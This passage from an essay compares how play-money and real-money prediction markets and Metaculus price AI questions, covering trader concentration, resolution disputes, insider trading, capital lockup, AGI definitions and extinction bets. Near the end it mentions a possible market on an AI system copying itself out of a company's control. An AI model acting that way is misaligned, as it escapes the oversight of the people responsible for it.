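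The 8-point difference is too uncertain to show that mana markets recover faster. The researchers chose 110 markets to have an 80% chance of detecting any remaining effect within a week. Telling 43% from 51% is much harder, and only some of the 110 markets were recently active. Manifold closed most sweepcash markets on the last day of data collection, so the full sample covers only six days.

The two sets of markets also differed in ways besides currency. Manifold's staff picked the sweepcash questions, and those markets had about 14 traders on average at the time of the bet, compared with 27 for the mana markets. Each sweepcash market also shared a page with a mana market on the same question, so its traders had a second price to check. If a second price helps prices recover, as the Metaculus result suggests, this should have favoured the sweepcash markets.

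Mana had value during the first experiment because users could still donate it to charity. In the week after Manifold announced a lower donation rate, the value given to the most popular charity rose more than 200-fold. The experiment therefore compared cash with charity money. Users can no longer donate mana, so today's traders may have less reason to correct a price than those in the experiment did.

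### The French trader on Polymarket

During the 2024 US election, one trader moved the price on Polymarket, a real-money market much larger than Manifold. From mid-October, the French trader known as Theo bet between $30 million and $75 million on Trump (reporters' estimates vary). Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that until then, Polymarket had given Trump about 4 points more than Metaculus did, and the two had moved together. At the height of Theo's buying, the difference was 13 points. Prices on the other real-money sites rose with Polymarket's because traders could profit from any difference between them. Manifold's price didn't follow because its users could not cash out mana to make that trade.

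Alexander estimated that without Theo, Polymarket would have ended with Trump's odds at about 54% instead of 60%. He pointed out that Theo might have pushed them to 90% with ten times as much money, and perhaps only to 56% with half as much, even though Trump's real chances would have been the same in each case.

Anyone who believed the race was even could have paid 40 cents for shares against Trump that they valued at 50. Under the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake on a favourable bet, they would risk (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) of their wealth, or about $166,000 for a millionaire. Alexander thought almost nobody would bet that much. Matching Theo would take 15,000 to 35,000 people betting $2,000 each, and Americans needed a VPN and a cryptocurrency wallet to use the site.

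Trump won, and Theo had paid for private polls, so he may have known something others didn't. Alexander was unimpressed by the polls because many smart people had equally good arguments for the other side. His claim that the price was wrong depends mostly on trusting Metaculus, but his yacht argument holds without it and applies to any market where one person has far more money than the rest.

*Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari, 2026) found that 1% of Polymarket's wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume in Kalshi's 2024 election markets, and that their positions did not follow their politics. This answers the worry that prices reflect a partisan crowd, but it doesn't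 rule out distortion by one very large trader, who could easily be among the frequent ones.

Real money makes prominent markets expensive to move. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, identified 44,976 occasions when concentrated one-sided trading moved a price by at least 5 points. They divided the typical cost of a 5-point move by the chance that journalists would quote that market within a week, and got $700,000 to $1 million per quoted move. Obscure markets were cheaper to move, but journalists quoted them proportionally less often. Many of these traders may have been reacting to news, so the study does not show that anyone was manipulating prices.

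Real money can also give traders a reason to cheat. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that traders were manipulating the prices used to settle Polymarket's cryptocurrency contracts. Polymarket switched to settling on an average price over time, which sharply reduced the manipulation.

Real-money markets can also be easy to distort when few people trade in them. In March 2026, a critic checked the standing offers in a Polymarket question that Alexander had quoted, on whether the AI company Anthropic would be valued at $500 billion or more that year. Moving the price from 90% to 75% would have cost at most about $370. A commenter objected that keeping a price at the wrong level costs far more than moving it there. That is probably true, but the wrong price would still have misled anyone who looked it up before other traders corrected it.

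## Whether any platform can price distant AI outcomes

Traders who see that the price on a distant question is wrong may have to wait years to be paid for correcting it. The real-money sites mostly avoid this problem by listing AI questions that close within months.

### What real money covers, and who decides

Polymarket runs a monthly market on which company has the best AI model, and it resolves to the company at the top of Arena's leaderboard. In mid-October 2026, traders gave Google a 70% chance, Anthropic 23% and OpenAI less than 1%, as 吳 reported in *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (2026). These are forecasts of how Arena's users will vote, so a trader could think OpenAI had the strongest model and still bet against it. Asterisk argues that experts don't consider Arena a credible measure of which model is best.

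A market's resolution rules can matter as much as the models' performance. According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the year-end market ranks companies alphabetically if they tie exactly, so Google would beat xAI. If Arena shut down permanently, that market would use another source, but a market on the top score would resolve NO under the rules in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*. The top-score market had attracted $95,000 in total trading by June 2026, but only $38 in the previous day.

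When traders dispute a Polymarket result, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so everyone tries to vote with the majority, and the true answer is usually the safest guess. Astral Codex Ten describes one clear failure, in a market on a minerals deal between the US and Ukraine. Traders holding YES called for a vote while Polymarket's staff were away. With two minutes left, an employee recommended NO, then switched to YES after seeing it was too late to change the result.

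More often the wording is at fault. Traders bet over $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American site by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). The company then let in a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that counted as a launch. AI companies also give models to testers before the public, so traders can have the same disagreement about a model's release date.

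Kalshi's staff settle its markets, including a set of nine contracts on which company will lead LiveBench's coding ranking on the morning of 31 December 2026. In August, bids on Anthropic were close to 60 cents, while a panel of eight experts gave it a median chance of 35%, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company Kalshi had not listed would win, in which case all nine contracts would pay nothing. Abacus.AI, which had the fifth-ranked model, was not on the list. If the 9.5% estimate was right, the nine YES prices should add up to about 90 cents, and a reader who scales them up to 100% will overstate every company's chances.

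MNX, the real-money exchange that Stephen Grugett started with his Manifold colleague Ian Philips, has a contract called ECI26. It lets traders bet on the highest score any AI will reach in 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 37 benchmarks. Grugett told Alexander that MNX is meant for hedging. A company that would lose money if AI progress sped up or slowed down can buy a contract that pays out if that happens. Hedgers will accept an expected loss in exchange for protection, which gives better-informed traders someone to trade with.

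Manifold has a play-money version of the question, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* In April 2026, it had 28 traders and gave a 72% chance of a score between 165 and 180. Its rules exclude systems whose computing power costs more than paying a human to do the same task. The resolver may also count models tested after the year ends, and the forecaster Eli Lifland has the final say. Traders on the two sites could therefore agree about AI progress and still set different prices.

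In October 2026 MNX added futures on AI companies' valuations that expire at the end of 2027. BigGo Finance's *Crypto Exchange MNX Debuts 2027-Expiry Futures on OpenAI and Anthropic Valuations* (2026) reports that if a company stays private, its futures settle on funding rounds or secondary-market prices, and that MNX can set the price itself as a last resort. MNX did not yet accept American customers.

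Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)* copies a futures price from MNX, where traders stake real money, so that Manifold users can bet mana on it. The day before Anthropic's stock market listing that November, it displayed a value of $1,739 billion, close to the first-day close of roughly $1.75 trillion reported by the Associated Press. People could easily credit Manifold's users with that accuracy, but the price came from MNX's traders, who were looking only one day ahead.

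Few real-money AI contracts extend much further ahead than MNX's. The derivatives exchange CME planned futures on the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips, as Armani reported in *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (2026). CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes monthly contracts up to 36 months ahead. Their prices would forecast chip rents, which are some evidence of demand for AI but not much evidence of what AI will be able to do.

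### What insiders know

Some people who trade on AI companies work for them. OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a Wired report. The data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions around OpenAI events since 2023, including those of 13 new accounts that staked $309,486 before the company launched its browser, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*.

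American prosecutors have also charged a Google engineer with making more than $1 million on Polymarket from inside information. That case concerned what people were searching for on Google, not AI models, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). The engineer has asked the court to dismiss the charges.

Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who want an accurate price. That is plausible for a product launch next month, which hundreds of employees may know about. No employee knows whether AI will do most human work by 2040, so insiders can't do much to make prices on such distant outcomes more accurate.

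### Why nobody corrects a distant price

In February 2022 Manifold traders gave a wrestler with no political experience, who had not announced a campaign, a 9% chance of becoming US president. Astral Codex Ten explained that nobody corrected the price because the return was too small. Someone who spent 1,000 mana on NO, a new user's whole starting balance, would push the price down to 2% and earn 35 mana after two and a half years. That is about 1.4% a year, and the mana would be unavailable for better bets in the meantime, a problem forecasters call capital lockup.

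Suppose the true chance of an event is π, the market resolves in T years, and traders want a return of r a year. A YES share is worth π/(1+r)^T to them today, so they will buy it only below that price. A NO share is worth (1−π)/(1+r)^T and costs 1 minus the YES price, so they will buy it only if the YES price is above 1 − (1−π)/(1+r)^T. Between those two YES prices, neither share offers the return traders want.

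For a required return of 4% a year, the range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct is:

| True chance | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9% to 5.8% | 1.6% to 19.5% | 1.4% to 33.8% |
| 50% | 48.1% to 51.9% | 41.1% to 58.9% | 33.8% to 66.2% |

The range is equally wide whatever the true chance, but for unlikely events nearly all of it lies above that chance. A five-year market on an AI disaster could sit at 15% even if every trader thought the chance was 2%. The calculation assumes that traders hold their shares until the market resolves. A trader who expects others to change their minds soon can buy now and sell to them, so a prominent market may be more accurate than the table implies.

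Interest on open bets narrows the range. In late 2025 Kalshi was paying 3.25% a year and Polymarket a variable 4% on some long-dated markets. At Kalshi's rate, a trader who wants 4% gives up only 0.75% a year by waiting. For the five-year event with a 2% chance, the top of the range falls from 19.5% to about 6%. But nobody can count on these rates for five years, since Kalshi's had been 4.05% earlier in 2025.

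Manifold dropped its own 5% interest in early 2026 and now relies on loans. If a trader could borrow back 80% of a stake for free and use it elsewhere, the top of the range would also be about 6%. Free loans of 1% to 3% of a position per day would take one to three months to reach 80%, even if Manifold didn't cap them below that. Paid loans cost about 11.6%, so they don't help a trader who wants 4% a year.

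Alexander had suggested a narrower loan in 2022 of 10 mana, interest-free and usable in only one market. He would have bet his on NO and made about 1 mana, and he estimated that 200 users doing the same would push the wrestler's probability down to 1%. But he saw that users might sell their shares at once and bet the loan on a market that resolves sooner. Manifold would have to prevent that, or the loan would not help distant markets.

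On a play-money site, a skilled trader can increase a small mana balance quickly on markets that resolve soon, and so might reasonably want 20% a year from a long one. At that rate, the range for the same five-year event runs from 0.8% to 60.6%. Traders who want such returns also tend to end up with more mana, and so with more influence on prices. Some forecasters think play money has an advantage on distant outcomes because its users don't much care when they get paid, which may be true of casual users.

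Metaculus doesn't have this problem, because its users stake nothing, but it gives them no reason to work hard on distant questions. If one user forecasts a 2% chance of an event in 2040 and another forecasts 20%, neither gains nor loses points on it until then, by which time both may have left the site. A user who wants to climb the rankings is better off spending the time on questions that resolve this year.

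Very little evidence shows which of these problems does more damage. Asterisk measured accuracy no more than 90 days before markets settled, even for the longest markets it studied. Nobody can yet score a large set of ten-year AI forecasts from any of these sites.

### When AGI will arrive, under four definitions

All four platforms have asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do what people can do across most fields. Their questions require quite different things:

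| Question | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a Turing test, does well on language puzzles and school mathematics, and learns the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, assembles a model car, and does well on a broad exam and programming problems |
| Manifold, "AGI When?" | An AI passes a long Turing test with expert judges trying to catch it out |
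| Kalshi and Polymarket, OpenAI and AGI | OpenAI announces AGI before the deadline |

In late 2025, the Metaculus medians were about 2028 for the weaker version and 2033 for the stricter one. Many of the same people forecast both, so the gap of about five years comes mostly from the difference in definition. A forecaster who expects software to improve quickly and robots slowly could give both dates without contradiction.

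Manifold's version doesn't require a robot to build anything, so an earlier date there than on Metaculus's stricter question wouldn't be evidence that play-money traders are more excitable. The real-money contracts differ even more, because they depend on an announcement by OpenAI. That involves the company's lawyers and marketing staff as well as its models, so OpenAI could announce AGI even if its models fail every test in the table, or announce nothing even if they pass them all.

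To find a real difference in belief between sites, a reader would need markets with the same definition, deadline and judge. The two markets on the Epoch index come closest, but they cover only 2026 and their rules differ.

Real-money prices on AGI can also differ from what traders believe about its probability, because AGI could change how much an extra dollar matters to them. If AGI makes everyone much richer, a dollar will matter less to the winner than it does now, so traders may pay less for YES than its expected payout. If they expect AGI to put them out of work, they may pay more, as insurance.

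### Betting on human extinction

A YES share on human extinction pays only if everyone is dead, so it is worth nothing to a buyer who plans to hold it, however likely they think extinction is. A NO share pays in every future where the buyer is alive to spend the money. A buyer who requires a 4% annual return would therefore pay up to about 82 cents for a five-year NO share, whether they put the risk at 1% or 90%. Any YES price from 0 to about 18% could persist, and readers could infer almost nothing from it about what traders believed.

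Someone can still buy YES at 3% and sell it at 6% if other people become more worried. The price can therefore respond to news, but the trade rewards predicting other traders' moods.

Metaculus points have the same problem. Forecasts of extinction can be scored only if humanity survives, so a user who cares about points does best by entering the lowest probability allowed, even if they think extinction is likely. Low stakes may help, because users lose little by ignoring the scoring and saying what they think. The forecasts are then a survey of people who chose to answer, which can be useful, but neither points nor mana makes it more reliable.

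One way round the problem is to pay the pessimist up front. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI is likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the bet's terms, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

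The terms, which people sometimes read as a 50% chance of doom, are also those of a 13-year loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could earn nothing above inflation elsewhere, the bet would favour him only if he thought the risk was over 50%. If he could earn 4%, he would need to think it was over about 17%. At 5.5%, he would break even with no risk of extinction at all. We can't infer his belief from the bet without knowing what the money was worth to him.

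Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to repay him. An exchange dealing with strangers would normally require a deposit to cover the repayment, but then the pessimist would have to lock up $200 to receive $100, leaving nothing extra to spend before the end. The arrangement works between two people with reputations to protect, but it is hard to turn into a market.

Interest rates offer a much larger version of the same trade. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people have less reason to save if they expect either extinction or AI that makes them rich. They would therefore lend less and borrow more, which should push up inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates. In their standard model, a 3% yearly risk of extinction, or about 60% over 30 years, should add about 3 percentage points to those rates. Rates were low, so they concluded that investors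 were not expecting transformative AI of either kind within 30 years.

A trader who bets on AI through bonds doesn't have to wait for the outcome. If other investors become convinced, rates rise and the trader profits straight away. But government deficits, central banks and borrowing to build data centres also move rates, so a rise would be hard to interpret, and it wouldn't show whether investors feared extinction or hoped for rapid growth. Low rates are more informative, but only about what most investors believe, because a few people who are right about AI can't borrow enough to move the world's bond markets.

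The remaining option is to bet on warning signs that would come before a disaster, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company's control. Those markets can pay out, and the ones with short deadlines avoid most of the lockup problem. But readers must still do the hardest part, which is to estimate how likely the warning sign is to lead to extinction. If a warning sign trades at 40%, a reader who thinks it would lead to extinction 5% of the time gets a 2% risk from that route, while a reader who thinks it would do so 50% of the time gets 20%. No market can settle which of them is right, because people who bet on extinction would again be paid only after everyone was dead.
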